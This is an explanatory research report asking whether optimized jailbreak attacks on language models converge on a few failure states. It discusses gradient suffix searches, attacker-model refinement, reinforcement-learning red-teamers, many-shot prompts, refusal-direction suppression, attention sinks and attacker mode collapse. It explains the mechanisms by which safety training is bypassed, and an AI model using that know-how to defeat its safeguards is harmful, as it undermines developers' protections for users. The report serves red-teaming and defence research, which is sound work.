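# Do optimized attacks on language models converge on a few recurring failure states?

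## The question and the attacks it concerns

An automated attack on a language model uses a program to search for inputs that make the model do something its developers trained it not to do. The program proposes a prompt, checks the model's response, and revises the prompt until the attack succeeds. Researchers have run such searches with very different methods since at least 2022, yet they often find similar tricks, and prompts found on one model often work on another.

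The resemblance between optimized attacks has two possible explanations. Language models may have only a few failure states, conditions in which safety training no longer governs their behaviour. A defender could then monitor for those states instead of trying to anticipate every possible prompt. Or the resemblance may come from the tools researchers use to search for attacks, in which case a defence based on it would miss attacks outside the range those tools search.

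### From predicting text to refusing requests

During pre-training, developers adjust a chat model's parameters until it is good at predicting what comes next in books, code, news and forum conversations. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) point out in *The Persona Selection Model* that predicting well requires some model of the people in the text. On their account, the pre-trained model can simulate many personas (characters with stable traits), both real and fictional.

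In post-training, the next stage, developers format the input as a dialogue between a user and an assistant, then reinforce the responses they like and make the others less probable. Among other habits, the model learns to refuse harmful requests. Anthropic's summary for lay readers describes post-training as promoting helpful responses and "suppressing" harmful ones. "Suppressing" is accurate because a harmful response can still have some probability afterward.

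A jailbreak is a change to a prompt that makes a model answer a request it would otherwise refuse. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) formalizes it as a transformation that turns a harmful prompt P into a new prompt P′. The target model, the one under attack, responds to P′. A judge then returns 1 if the response counts as harmful and 0 if not. The judge can be a person, a list of refusal phrases to check for, or another language model.

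The attack success rate is the share of attack attempts that the judge counts as successful. An "attempt" here usually means everything the attacker tries against one harmful request, and Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, write the common version out as

attack success rate = (requests with at least one response the judge accepts) ÷ (all requests).

Trying more times is enough to raise the chance that at least one response passes the judge. If each response passes independently with probability p, that chance is 1 − (1 − p)^K for K responses. With p = 0.01, it is 1% for one response and about 60% for ninety.

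### Five kinds of attack

The survey *SoK* (2026) sorts jailbreak methods into seven types by mechanism. Five kinds of attack are most relevant to whether optimized attacks converge on recurring failure states, and they differ mainly in what carries out the search and what the search rewards.

Gradient-optimized suffixes are strings of tokens (words or word fragments) that a program appends to a harmful request. In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) scored each suffix by how likely it made the model to open its response with a particular agreeable phrase that repeats the request. The program picks which tokens to swap using the gradient, a calculation of how small changes to the input would alter that score. It tests a batch of swaps, keeps the best and repeats. The resulting suffixes usually look like gibberish. Some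 also transferred, meaning that a suffix found on one model worked on another.

Refinement by an attacker model uses a second language model, instead of a gradient, to write the prompts. *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* (Chao, Robey and colleagues, 2023) describes a method in which the attacker model proposes a prompt, the target responds, and a judge scores the exchange. If the attempt fails, the attacker model receives the attempt and its score and writes another prompt. The standard setting runs 30 of these conversations for up to three rounds each, or at most 90 queries. The prompts are readable English, and the method needs no access to the target's internals.

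Reinforcement learning goes further by changing the attacker model's own parameters. The attacker writes a prompt, receives a reward when the target misbehaves, and becomes more likely to write similar prompts. Beutel, Xiao and colleagues (2024) trained attackers this way at OpenAI in *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning*. OpenAI's current system, described in *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026), is far larger and trains an attacker against a population of defending models, which train at the same time. The system focuses mostly on prompt injection, where the attack is placed in a web page or file that the target reads. Wallace and colleagues list variety among their design goals because trained attackers tend to produce only a few kinds of output, a problem called mode collapse.

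Variety-seeking search rewards attacks for being different from one another as well as for succeeding. *Manifold of Failure* (Munshi, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) sorts prompts into a grid of 625 cells by how indirectly they make their request and how much authority they claim. The search program altered existing prompts thousands of times and kept the most harmful one found for each cell. The resulting map shows where a model fails, including any basins, which are connected regions of prompt space where many different prompts lead to failure.

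Many-shot prompts need no optimization. The attacker fills a long prompt with invented exchanges in which an assistant complies with harmful requests, and puts the real request at the end. Given enough examples, the model continues the pattern. *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (2025) credits the discovery to Anil and colleagues, and notes that the attack worked on models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Mistral and Meta. The attack is a useful comparison because any failure state it shares with the optimized attacks cannot be a by-product of optimization.

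Recent models resist most of these attacks. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, published by the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence in mid-2026, tested three Anthropic models on 7,826 harmful requests. For the two attack families used against all three models, success rates were 2.72% for Fable 5, 5.76% for Opus 4.8 and 8.19% for the newer Fable 5.1. Most of the successful attacks adapted to the target's responses, while fixed disguises of the request had almost stopped working.

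### Activations and directions

Some of the evidence on recurrence comes from inside the target model. A language model processes text through a series of stages called layers. At each layer it computes a list of numbers, often thousands long, for every token. This list is called an activation. One can treat each activation as a point in space, and the difference between two points as a direction.

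Suppose the lists had only three numbers, and the average activation at some layer was (4, 1, 2) on harmful requests and (1, 1, 2) on harmless ones. The difference between the two averages, here (3, 0, 0), is the refusal direction. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) made this direction central to jailbreak research.

Steering means adding a direction to a model's activations, or subtracting one, while the model runs. In this toy model, subtracting (3, 0, 0) from a harmful request's activation of (4, 1, 2) gives (1, 1, 2), the activation of an average harmless request. A probe is a small classifier trained to detect a property from activations. Here it would only have to check whether the first number exceeds 2.5.

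### What could recur

"Attacks converge" can mean at least four things, and each needs its own evidence.

| What recurs | What would count as evidence | What could imitate it |
|---|---|---|
| Attack text | Separate searches, started from different prompts, arrive at the same wording or tactic | The searches began from similar seed prompts |
| Internal state | Different successful attacks move activations to the same place, or change them in the same way, and failed attacks do not | The prompts share a topic, length or format |
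| Output or persona | Unrelated attacks bring out the same harm or character, though neither request nor reward specified it | The prompt asked for that character |
| Failure across models | Separately trained models fail on the same prompts more often than their overall failure rates predict | Both models fail on nearly everything |

Attacks can be similar at one of these levels and different at another. A gibberish suffix and a polite role-play have no words in common, yet both might produce the same activations. A single template pasted around ten different requests gives near-identical attack text but ten unrelated answers.

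Suppose two jailbreaks succeed in the toy model, one leaving the activation at (1, 5, 2) and the other at (1, 1, −4). Both lower the first number from 4 to 1, which removes the mark of a harmful request. But the two points are about 7.2 units apart, more than twice the distance between the harmful and harmless averages. Whether the attacks converge therefore depends on whether a researcher measures only the refusal direction or compares all three numbers.

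The two attacks in this example switch off the same safeguard, and what the model does afterwards depends on the request. A stronger claim would be that attacks lead to the same behaviour whatever the request. One way to test which is true would be to attach a successful attack to a harmless question. The model should answer normally if the attack only removes refusal, but it should show hostility or unrequested harm if the attack causes that behaviour regardless of the request.

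Writers on jailbreaks have held versions of both ideas. Zou and colleagues optimized only the opening of a response, reasoning that a model put into a "state" where agreement is the likeliest opening would probably carry on and comply. Their reasoning requires only that the model leave its normal behavior. Cleo Nardo's March 2023 essay *The Waluigi Effect (mega-post)* conjectured that there is a particular state the model ends up in. Nardo argued that training a model to play a well-behaved character also makes the character's opposite easy to elicit, and that this opposite is an "attractor state", one that a conversation tends to fall into and not leave. A rude character may act politely for a while, but a polite one does not turn rude, so a single rude reply shows which one is speaking. Nardo offered the conjecture tentatively, based on theory and on reported conversations with Microsoft's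 Bing chatbot.

A 2025 survey, *A Comprehensive Security Analysis of Jailbreak Resilience in GPT and DeepSeek Models*, suggests that attacks do not converge on a single failure state. It describes attacks that suppress refusal in several ways, including reshaping the context and disguising the intent. The results also differ by task, as simple questions tend to yield harmful answers, while role-play and reasoning tasks lead the model to justify and elaborate on unsafe actions. This is a generalization across methods, though, and does not rule out a common internal change.

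### Directed and undirected search

When a hundred walkers all end up at one lake, we learn something about the shape of the land if they were told only to keep going downhill, but not if they were all given directions to the lake.

Most attack searches aim for an outcome chosen in advance. Zou and colleagues chose the phrase the model's reply should open with, and on the open-weight model Vicuna their method produced the exact target text for 88 of 100 strings. The attacked model often begins by agreeing, but this doesn't show that agreement is an attractor, because the search was optimizing for it. Chao and colleagues also give each search an objective, and Beutel and colleagues reward their attacker for meeting a specific goal.

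Undirected search is attack search that rewards any harmful result, without specifying a particular harm or wording. Earlier reinforcement-learning attackers came close to this because their reward was a general toxicity score. Munshi and colleagues also come close, since they describe their aim as exploring failures rather than "targeted harm" and score each response by whichever of ten harm categories it violates most. But they chose the ten categories, the two axes and the 100 seed prompts, so "undirected" is a matter of degree.

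A directed search can still be informative about whatever its objective did not specify. An objective that specifies the first few words of a response does not specify the activations that produce them. If suffixes with nothing visibly in common all produce those words through the same internal change, that shared change is a finding about the model.

### The null hypothesis

The claim to beat is that recurrence comes from the search method, the judge or the benchmark, and would disappear if researchers changed them.

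Search methods tend to produce certain kinds of attack. Beutel and colleagues observe that reinforcement learning tends to overfit the reward, so the attacker keeps giving nearly the same successful attack. Chao and colleagues instruct their attacker model with three templates, built on logical appeal, appeal to authority and role-play. If someone later sorted that model's prompts and found those three families, the result would reflect the instructions.

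A lenient judge can make attacks appear to produce a consistent failure state when they rarely succeed. Nguyen and colleagues tested attacks that translate a request into a language with little training data, such as Zulu or Hmong, on 50 requests and three models. A judge that only looked for refusal phrases counted 96.0% of the attacks as successes, while a language model that scored how specific and convincing the answers were counted 2.7%. The researchers read Vicuna's 50 final responses and found that 31 only translated the request back into English.

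The size of the distortion follows from a short formula in Chouldechova and colleagues. If a share α of responses is truly harmful, a judge on average reports

TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α),

where TPR is the share of harmful responses it catches and FPR the share of harmless ones it wrongly accepts. As *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) notes, these false positives directly inflate the attack success rate. Repetition makes it worse. Chao and colleagues measured a 23% false positive rate for a judge based on refusal phrases, on a sample of 100 responses. If such errors were independent, ten harmless responses to one request would produce at least one false success 93% of the time (1 − 0.77^10). And because a search keeps whatever its judge accepts, it will drift towards the kind of response that judge gets wrong.

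The choice of benchmark matters because many studies draw on the same few lists of harmful requests. One of these, AdvBench, was introduced by Zou and colleagues and contains 520 requests. *Intent Laundering* (Golchin and Wetter, 2026) found that over 45% of them are near-identical to another request on the list, at a similarity threshold of 0.95. At a looser threshold of 0.85, only about 11% are unique, compared with nearly 94% in an equally large sample of school mathematics problems. Attacks tested on such a list will elicit the same harms repeatedly because the list contains many versions of the same requests. The study that identified the refusal direction also took some of its harmful examples from AdvBench. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026), an interview study of red-teamers, found that those who reuse a dataset often inherit its definitions of harm, and that categories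 fixed in advance may miss harms nobody expected.

Sometimes the attack text contributes nothing to an attack's success. Nguyen and colleagues sent 50 unaltered AdvBench requests to Llama 2, 100 times each. For half of the requests, at least one response passed the stricter judge. An attack that makes many attempts will get some of these successes whatever its wording, so patterns among its successful prompts may mean very little.

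The null hypothesis can be tested. If the search causes the recurrence, attacking the same model with a different kind of search should change the pattern. If the judge causes it, people who read the responses should disagree with the judge. If the benchmark causes it, removing duplicates or starting without a list should break the pattern.

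## What gradient-optimized suffixes have in common

Researchers used gradient-based attacks on image classifiers, and then on text generators with no safety training, years before anyone attached a suffix to a harmful request. The image work is the better precedent for convergence because any wrong answer counted as a success. The text work shows how much the result depends on the search's target.

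### Two precedents

An image classifier gives each picture one label from a fixed list. *Universal adversarial perturbations* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, 2016) describes a search for a single faint pattern that would change the label of most pictures when added to them. A program worked through a set of training pictures. Whenever the current pattern failed to change a picture's label, the program calculated the smallest addition that would change it and added that to the pattern. If the pattern grew too strong, the program shrank it. No step favoured a particular wrong label.

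The finished pattern changed the label that GoogLeNet, a classifier with 1,000 labels, gave to 78.9% of the pictures in a separate test set. The researchers drew an arrow from each label to the wrong label that most of its pictures received. The arrows formed separate groups, and most arrows in a group pointed at the same label. The researchers hypothesized that these "dominant labels" occupy large regions of the space of possible images, which would make them easy to reach from many different images.

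Attacks can look unrelated and still exploit the same structure. When the researchers shuffled the training pictures and ran the program again, they got a different pattern each time. Among five such patterns, no pair had a cosine similarity above 0.1, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. The researchers also computed, for each picture, the direction of the smallest change that would alter its label, and most of these directions lay within a small subset of the available dimensions. On another classifier, CaffeNet, a random pattern from 100 of those dimensions changed the label of nearly 38% of new pictures, compared with 10% for a random pattern from the whole space.

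The dominant labels may instead arise because the pattern influences the classifier more than the picture beneath it does. *FG-UAP* (2022), which computed universal patterns by a different method, also found that a few labels dominated, and the most frequent one was the label the classifier gave to the pattern alone. If this explanation is right, the dominant label depends on the pattern as well as the classifier, and a new pattern could produce a different dominant label.

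Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019) applied the idea to text in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*. A universal trigger is a short sequence of tokens that pushes a model towards a chosen kind of output whatever other text accompanies it. One of their targets was GPT-2, an early text generator from OpenAI. They searched for a trigger that would raise the probability of a collection of racist tweets, and found a nonsensical one six tokens long. Of the 100 samples GPT-2 then produced, 98 were racial or offensive and 63 contained an explicitly racist statement.

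The subject of the output depended on the target set, and a set of recipes would presumably have produced a trigger for recipes. But the output didn't depend on the exact wording of the targets. Thirty handwritten statements worked about as well as the tweets, and GPT-2 responded with long rants of its own. The trigger included the name of an ethnic group, but that name alone produced explicit racism in only 2% of samples, and the trigger still worked with other groups' names in its place. The experiment therefore shows that a few tokens were enough to make GPT-2 produce a whole genre of racist writing, but it can't show whether GPT-2's failures tend towards racism when the attack doesn't target it.

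In another experiment, Wallace and colleagues could explain why the attack text worked. The task was to judge whether one sentence follows from another, and the best one-word triggers closely matched the words most strongly associated with a particular answer in the training data. To check this explanation, the researchers skipped the search and took three words from the top of a list ranked by that association. Each word cut one model's accuracy from about 89% to under 4% on pairs where the second sentence does follow from the first. The search had found words that exploit a shortcut already present in the training data. The researchers had no such explanation for the nonsense that worked on GPT-2.

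### What the suffix objective fixes

Zou and colleagues applied a similar search to chat models, but targeted the first words of the reply instead of a subject. Most later research on suffixes uses their method, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG).

Let x be the whole prompt, including the suffix, and let y₁, …, y_H be the tokens of the affirmative opening that the researchers have chosen. The search looks for the suffix that minimizes

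L(x) = −log p(y₁, …, y_H | x),

the negative log probability that the model's reply starts with those tokens. The probability of the opening is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the prompt and the tokens before it. If the opening has a one-in-a-million chance, L is about 13.8. If a suffix raises that chance to one half, L falls to about 0.69.

A 20-token suffix with a vocabulary of 32,000 allows 640,000 single-token swaps, too many to try at every step. The gradient provides an estimate for every swap, but the estimates are rough because a gradient describes tiny changes, while a swap replaces a whole token. The program therefore uses the estimates only to make a shortlist, runs the model on a random sample of the shortlist to get exact values, and makes the best swap it has tested.

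The formula contains no reward for readable text, so the results look like gibberish, and the search can choose from about 10⁹⁰ possible suffixes of that length. Ball, Hasrati and colleagues obtained 100 distinct suffixes for each of 100 harmful requests by changing only the random seed (*Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, 2025).

The formula fixes the start of the reply, so the openings are alike by design, but it doesn't constrain the rest. A reply could open with the chosen phrase and refuse in the next sentence, and L would be just as low. Zou and colleagues worried that if they targeted only the first word, the search might find a suffix that cancels the request and asks for something harmless, which the model would also agree to. They therefore used a target phrase that repeats the request.

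The formula doesn't include activations either. The model computes the probability of the opening through a series of layers, and many different changes to their activations could raise it.

### Attention sinks

One internal change that optimized suffixes may have in common involves attention, the mechanism that lets a model use earlier tokens when it processes later ones. At each layer, every token has weights that determine how much it draws from each token before it. Tokens that receive far more weight than their meaning would justify are called attention sinks. The first token of a text is the usual example. Sinks are a normal part of a working model, and *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models* describes them as crucial for fluent output.

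*LLM Jailbreaks Exploit Attention Sinks*, a 2026 conference paper, reports that tokens in adversarial suffixes tend to become attention sinks. With the attack left in place, amplifying the sinks' influence raised attack success by up to 276%, and weakening it cut success by up to 84%. These changes are relative, so a 276% increase would take a success rate from 10% to 37.6%, and an 84% cut would take one from 50% to 8%.

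The sinks have this effect by shifting the model's activations along the refusal direction. The shifts accumulate from layer to layer until the activations align with refusal much less than they otherwise would. The same pattern appeared in several models and with several suffix methods. Because the result comes from intervening on the sinks, it is stronger evidence than a correlation would be, although even the largest cut left some attacks working.

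*Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* (2025) gives a compatible account of GCG. It identifies the critical step as the flow of information from the suffix to the last few tokens before the reply, which are formatting markers that the chat software adds. The suffixes that work on the widest range of requests dominate this step most strongly. *Attention Slipping* (2025) reports a change in attention shared by suffixes, refined templates and many-shot prompts.

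But attention patterns depend on where the optimized tokens sit. In *Beyond Suffixes*, Eddoubi, Abdullahi and Hassan (2026) ran GCG with the tokens placed before the request instead of after it. On 100 requests, prefixes succeeded 60% of the time against Qwen 2.5 and 71% against Mistral, compared with 45% and 94% for suffixes. In the successful prefix attacks they examined on Llama 2, attention at most layers stayed mainly on the harmful request, and only the earlier layers attended more to the optimized tokens.

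So an attack can succeed without drawing most of the attention in the later layers. Suffixes may draw attention partly because they sit right next to the reply. Eddoubi and colleagues averaged attention over all the optimized tokens, which could have diluted a single strong sink, so their result does not rule out sinks in prefixes. They suggest combining attention with other internal measures, such as refusal directions.

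Another reason not to read too much into attention alone comes from *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026), which studied jailbreaks that wrap a request in ordinary wording. Attention moved to the wrapper by nearly the same amount whether the model complied or refused. A researcher who looked only at the successful attacks might have mistaken this shift for their cause. Attention did play some part, since removing a few carefully selected attention heads (the units that compute attention) reduced compliance.

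### The push away from refusal

The evidence for a common push away from refusal is better, partly because it includes failed attacks. The 2024 study that introduced the refusal direction reported that suffixes suppress it. Ball and colleagues then measured the effect on a much larger scale. For each of four models, they tried 10,000 suffixes, each on the 99 requests it had not been optimized for. This gave 990,000 pairs of request and suffix per model, many of them unsuccessful. A language model judged the replies and agreed with human reviewers 98.65% of the time in a validation test.

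For each pair, the researchers measured what they call the suffix push, which is how far the suffix moved the model's activation back along the refusal direction. They also measured the orthogonal shift, which is how far the activation moved in all other directions combined. In the three-number model from the previous section, a harmful request starts at (4, 1, 2) and only the first number tracks refusal. A suffix that moves it to (1, 5, 2) has a push of 3 and an orthogonal shift of 4.

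They then estimated how the two measures relate to success, controlling for how strongly each request aligned with refusal before the suffix was added. The table gives their regression coefficients as odds ratios. Each entry is the factor that multiplies the odds of success when a measure rises by one standard deviation and the other factors are at their average.

| Target model | Larger push | Larger orthogonal shift |
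|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 | × 21 | × 1.3 |
| Vicuna | × 32 | × 0.46 |
| Llama 2 | × 37 | × 0.76 |
| Llama 3.2 | × 2.9 | × 1.7 |

Suffixes that push further away from the refusal direction succeed more often on all four models, and the relationship is very strong on three of them. The orthogonal shift has a much smaller effect, and on Vicuna and Llama 2 a larger shift slightly reduces success. The three most successful suffixes for each model sharply reduced alignment with the refusal direction, while the three least successful barely changed it.

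Shared subject matter explains little of this. A suffix was only slightly more likely to work on a new request if that request resembled the original. Similarity accounted for less than 5% of the variation in success on every model.

Ball and colleagues also tried adding a term to GCG's loss that rewards the push. On 20 requests to Llama 3.2, the success rate rose from 1.38% to 2.14% at the best setting, but fell below its starting point when the reward was too strong. In a smaller test, rewarding orthogonal shift raised the success rate from 1.45% to 2.65%. Both results suggest that the push and orthogonal shift help attacks succeed and are not just by-products of success. But the gains are small, and optimizing too strongly for the push loses something else the attack needs.

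The direction of the shift also changes little during a search. In *Jailbreak Attack Initializations as Extractors of Compliance Directions*, LeVi, Himelstein and colleagues (2025) found cosine similarities of 0.91 or higher between the activation shifts at successive stages of a suffix search on Llama 2.

### Different suffixes, one safeguard

The shared objective may explain why such different strings have the same effect. Each string is optimized to make the model open with agreement, and a model that is agreeing is not refusing at that moment. If refusal depends largely on one direction, then almost any string that meets the objective has to weaken that direction, even though the objective doesn't specify this.

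Because the push along a single direction predicts success, the finding suggests that refusal does not depend on many separate mechanisms, with different suffixes defeating different ones. The prediction is much weaker on Llama 3.2, where the push, the orthogonal shift, the request's initial alignment and their interactions together explain about 19% of the variation, compared with 50% to 69% on the other three models. Llama 3.2 was also among the harder models to attack, so a single direction may best explain success on models whose safety training is easiest to defeat.

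Suffixes can also share a push without bringing the model to the same state. The orthogonal shift measures only distance, so two suffixes with the same score could have moved the activation in opposite directions. These measurements therefore can't establish whether successful suffixes move a model into one region of activation space or into many, all low on refusal. If there are many, "failure state" would describe the absence of a safeguard, and a defender who knew one region would not know the others.

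Suffixes also provide little evidence about what a model tends to do once it stops refusing. The attacker chooses the harmful request and optimizes the suffix to make the model agree to it, so a harmful answer to that request is the expected result. This is unlike the dominant labels in image classifiers, which appeared even though the search favored no particular wrong answer. A comparable experiment on a chat model would have to leave the type of harm unspecified.

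The evidence also comes mostly from GCG and related searches on small open-weight models, since GCG needs a model's gradients. Other search methods might bypass refusal through a different mechanism, or trigger the same mechanism with readable prompts.

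## Why trained attackers narrow to a few prompts

Attacker models trained by reinforcement learning write readable English, so readers can see how similar their prompts are. In *Stable-GFlowNet*, Kwon, Baek and colleagues (2026) trained a small attacker with PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, and had it write 1,024 prompts. About 92% of them made the target model misbehave, but when a program grouped the successful prompts by meaning, there were only three distinct attacks.

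The attacker's narrowing to three attacks is mode collapse, which training can produce even when the target has many weaknesses. The narrowing would be good evidence that the target has few failure states if the attacker had settled on those three because nothing else worked.

### The training loop

In each round of training, the attacker model writes a prompt, the target model answers, and the judge scores the exchange. A training algorithm then uses the score as a reward to update the attacker, making high-scoring prompts more probable and low-scoring ones less probable.

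The basic reward does not depend on novelty, so an attacker that has already written a successful prompt a thousand times earns the full reward for writing it again.

Researchers usually add a penalty for moving away from the starting model, which is the attacker as it was before this training. The penalty keeps the prompts readable. Let p(x) be the probability that the attacker writes prompt x, p_ref(x) the probability that the starting model writes it, and r(x) the average reward it earns. Training then tries to maximize

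average reward − β × KL(p ‖ p_ref).

The KL term is the average of log(p(x)/p_ref(x)) over the attacker's own prompts. It is zero for an unchanged attacker and grows as the attacker departs from the starting model. The number β sets the strength of the penalty. The attacker that does best on this objective has

p(x) ∝ p_ref(x) · exp(r(x)/β).

*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) gives a short proof. At the optimum, moving a little probability from one prompt to another can't improve the total, so r(x) − β log(p(x)/p_ref(x)) must be the same for every prompt. Solving for p(x) gives the formula.

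Suppose the starting model writes only two families of prompt. Family A makes up 60% of its output, and each prompt in it succeeds half the time. Family B makes up the other 40%, and each prompt in it succeeds 30% of the time. The odds of A against B start at 0.6/0.4 = 1.5, and the formula multiplies them by exp((0.5 − 0.3)/β).

With β = 0.1, the factor is e² ≈ 7.4. The odds rise to about 11 to 1, and A's share becomes about 92%. With β = 0.02, the factor is e¹⁰ ≈ 22,000, and A's share exceeds 99.99%. Family B still succeeds 30% of the time, but the attacker almost never writes it.

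The penalty keeps the narrowing from being total. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that every option the starting model could produce keeps some probability, and concludes that the penalty prevents mode collapse. In practice, the remaining probability can be too small to matter. With β = 0.02, family B accounts for about one prompt in 33,000, so a sample of 1,024 prompts would contain none from family B about 97% of the time. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces the pressure to collapse to the goal of maximizing average reward, which the penalty opposes but does not remove.

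Equal success rates don't guarantee variety either. If A and B both succeeded half the time, the formula would leave their shares at 60% and 40%. A family that the starting model rarely writes would stay rare even if it worked as well as the others. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning for Generative Modelling Is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen et al., 2026) concludes that the objective itself reduces diversity, whichever algorithm optimizes it.

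The formula describes the end point of ideal training. Real attackers are further limited because they learn only from prompts they have tried. Once an attacker finds an approach that works, it spends most of its attempts on it and may never find the alternatives.

### A search with no harm specified

In most studies, the attacker receives a harmful request and has to get the target to answer it. *Active Attacks* (Yun, St-Charles et al., 2025) gave its attacker no request. The attacker's only reward for causing harm was based on a toxicity classifier's estimate of the probability that the target's response was harmful. The classifier recognizes 11 hazard categories, from violent crime to sexual content, and a response in any of them earned reward. Among the experiments with trained attackers, this is the closest to an undirected search.

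Yun and colleagues compared three earlier training methods. REINFORCE trains the attacker only to maximize reward. PPO with a novelty bonus adds reward for prompts whose embeddings (lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning) differ from those of other prompts. A generative flow network, or GFlowNet, trains the attacker to write each prompt with the probability given by the formula above, rather than to maximize reward.

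All three methods collapsed to a narrow set of prompts. With a small Qwen 2.5 model as the target, REINFORCE's six example prompts were two wordings of one question about getting into a secure network. The novelty method's six were all about weaknesses in computer networks, and GFlowNet's six were all about finding someone's home or current location. The novelty method and GFlowNet still scored fairly well on the usual measure of variety, the distance between embeddings, because their prompts differed in detail. Yun and colleagues therefore introduced a second measure, which amounts to the chance that two randomly chosen prompts fall in different hazard categories.

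The three methods did not find the same failure. The classifier put the network prompts under non-violent crimes and the address prompts under privacy. If the target had one dominant failure, all three methods should have found it, so the category depended at least partly on the search method.

Repeated runs of the same method may also have settled on different categories of prompts. Yun and colleagues ran each method three times and did not list the categories for each run, but their defence results suggest that the runs differed. After they retrained the Qwen target to refuse REINFORCE's prompts, it withstood an average of 66.44% of the novelty method's prompts, with a standard deviation of 46.91 points across the three runs. With that average, the percentages can only vary that much if two runs were near 100% and one was near zero.

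One of the two high scores probably comes from a run in which the novelty attacker never learned to attack, since even the original target withstood nearly all the prompts from one run. In the other two runs, training on REINFORCE's prompts protected the target almost completely in one and hardly at all in the other. This could be because the two methods found the same weakness in one run and different weaknesses in the other. The published examples of collapse all come from the Qwen model, so we don't know whether the category also varies with the target.

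Yun and colleagues' own method, Active Attacks, removes each weakness after the attacker finds it. At regular intervals during training, they fine-tuned the target to refuse the successful prompts collected so far. They then reset the attacker to its starting model and cleared its store of past prompts. Once the target refuses questions about home addresses, these questions earn no reward, and the new attacker has to find other kinds of prompts. GFlowNet with this procedure uncovered prompts in 6 of the 11 categories and took about 6% more training time than GFlowNet alone.

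The researchers retrained one copy of the Qwen target on GFlowNet's prompts and another on prompts from Active Attacks, then attacked each copy with the other method's prompts. GFlowNet's prompts succeeded 0.07% of the time against the copy trained on Active Attacks, while prompts from Active Attacks succeeded 31.28% of the time against the copy trained on GFlowNet. The second figure had a standard deviation of about 26 points across runs. Averaged over all four targets, the rates were 0.24% and 28.14%. Kwon and colleagues found a similar imbalance between GFlowNet, at 0.03%, and their own more stable version of it, at 22.53%.

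Yun and colleagues also tested every retrained target against prompts from six sources, including simple methods with no reinforcement learning. Targets retrained on GFlowNet's prompts withstood 91.00% on average, and those retrained on prompts from Active Attacks withstood 99.71%. These averages make the weaker defence look better than it was, because two of the six sources produced prompts that even the original targets withstood about 98% of the time. (Retraining as a defence comes up again later in the report.)

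These results suggest that a collapsed attacker can miss weaknesses. GFlowNet stopped at one category, but the same kind of attacker found other weaknesses once that category no longer earned a reward.

The six categories probably overstate the variety of real failures, because two of the successful prompts exploited mistakes by the classifier rather than weaknesses in the target. One asked for the standard treatment for tetanus. The target named the appropriate antitoxin, and the classifier counted the exchange under specialized advice. The other asked for a US senator's phone number, and the target pointed to the senator's official website.

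The starting model also limits the search. Kwon and colleagues trained GFlowNet attackers under different constraints and counted the distinct successful attacks. With the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model, they found 14. When they replaced the penalty with a filter that only rejected prompts containing very improbable words, they found 67. With no constraint they found none, because the attacker drifted into gibberish that the classifier scored as moderately toxic. The penalty therefore prevents the drift into gibberish but contributes to the narrow range of attacks.

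Benchmarks can influence the starting model too. Kwon and colleagues, who adopted much of Yun and colleagues' set-up, first trained their attacker on harmful prompts from two existing collections, including AdvBench, which has many near-duplicate requests. An attacker trained this way isn't given a request to follow, but it is already more likely to produce prompts with the subjects and phrasings found in AdvBench.

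### Narrowing when the request is fixed

When researchers supply the request, the attacker can't vary the harm much, but it can still choose how to ask. *Learning to Attack and Defend* (Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker trained at Microsoft to get GPT-4.1 to answer requests from AdvBench. By the end of training, it almost always presented the request as research for a thriller or crime novel.

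They used group-relative policy optimization (GRPO), which compares several attempts at the same request. It scores each attempt by subtracting the group's average reward from the attempt's reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. Suppose the attacker writes 16 prompts for one request, and 4 succeed with a reward of 1 while 12 fail with a reward of 0. Each success gets a score of about +1.7 and each failure about −0.6. The update makes the four successful prompts more probable, even if they are nearly identical. If all 16 succeed, every score is zero, and the reward gives the attacker no incentive to try another approach.

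Bullwinkel and colleagues tried two ways to keep the attacker's word choice less predictable. The first rewarded unpredictability in the opening words. The attacker then used training courses, documentaries and consultancy projects as well as novels, but every prompt still placed the request in a harmless fictional or professional setting. The success rate fell from 83.9% to 73.4%. The second balanced the updates to hold unpredictability steady, and it changed neither the success rate nor the dominant strategy.

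Both methods act on individual words, and an attacker can vary its words without changing its strategy. Bonuses for varied prompts have a similar weakness. *PIPETTE* (2026), a study of prompt injection, found that trained attackers could earn these bonuses by rewording a few strategies. *CoFiBreak* (2026) points out that distances between embeddings also reflect the content of the requests, so a set of prompts can look varied just because the requests differ.

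Chris Tava at Microsoft avoided that problem by comparing only prompts written for the same request. Tava (2026), in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, defined attack diversity retention (ADR) as

ADR = Σ_b d_b(now) ÷ Σ_b d_b(before training).

Here b is a request, and d_b is the average embedding distance between pairs of prompts the attacker writes for it. In one of Tava's runs, the average distance fell 40%, from 0.228 to 0.137, which gives an ADR of 0.60.

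Tava trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen attacker with GRPO against Microsoft's small Phi-4-mini model. After every two updates to the attacker, it updated the target once, training it to refuse attacks that had worked. Tava measured ADR on eight prompts that the attacker wrote for each of 26 AdvBench requests it hadn't trained on.

After 24 attacker updates, ADR was 0.63, 0.61 and 0.63 in three runs. Meanwhile, the share of requests for which the first prompt worked on the original target rose from 4% to 85% in the first run, and from zero to 58% and 77% in the other two. In two runs, the narrowing came only after ADR had risen to 1.41 and 1.66.

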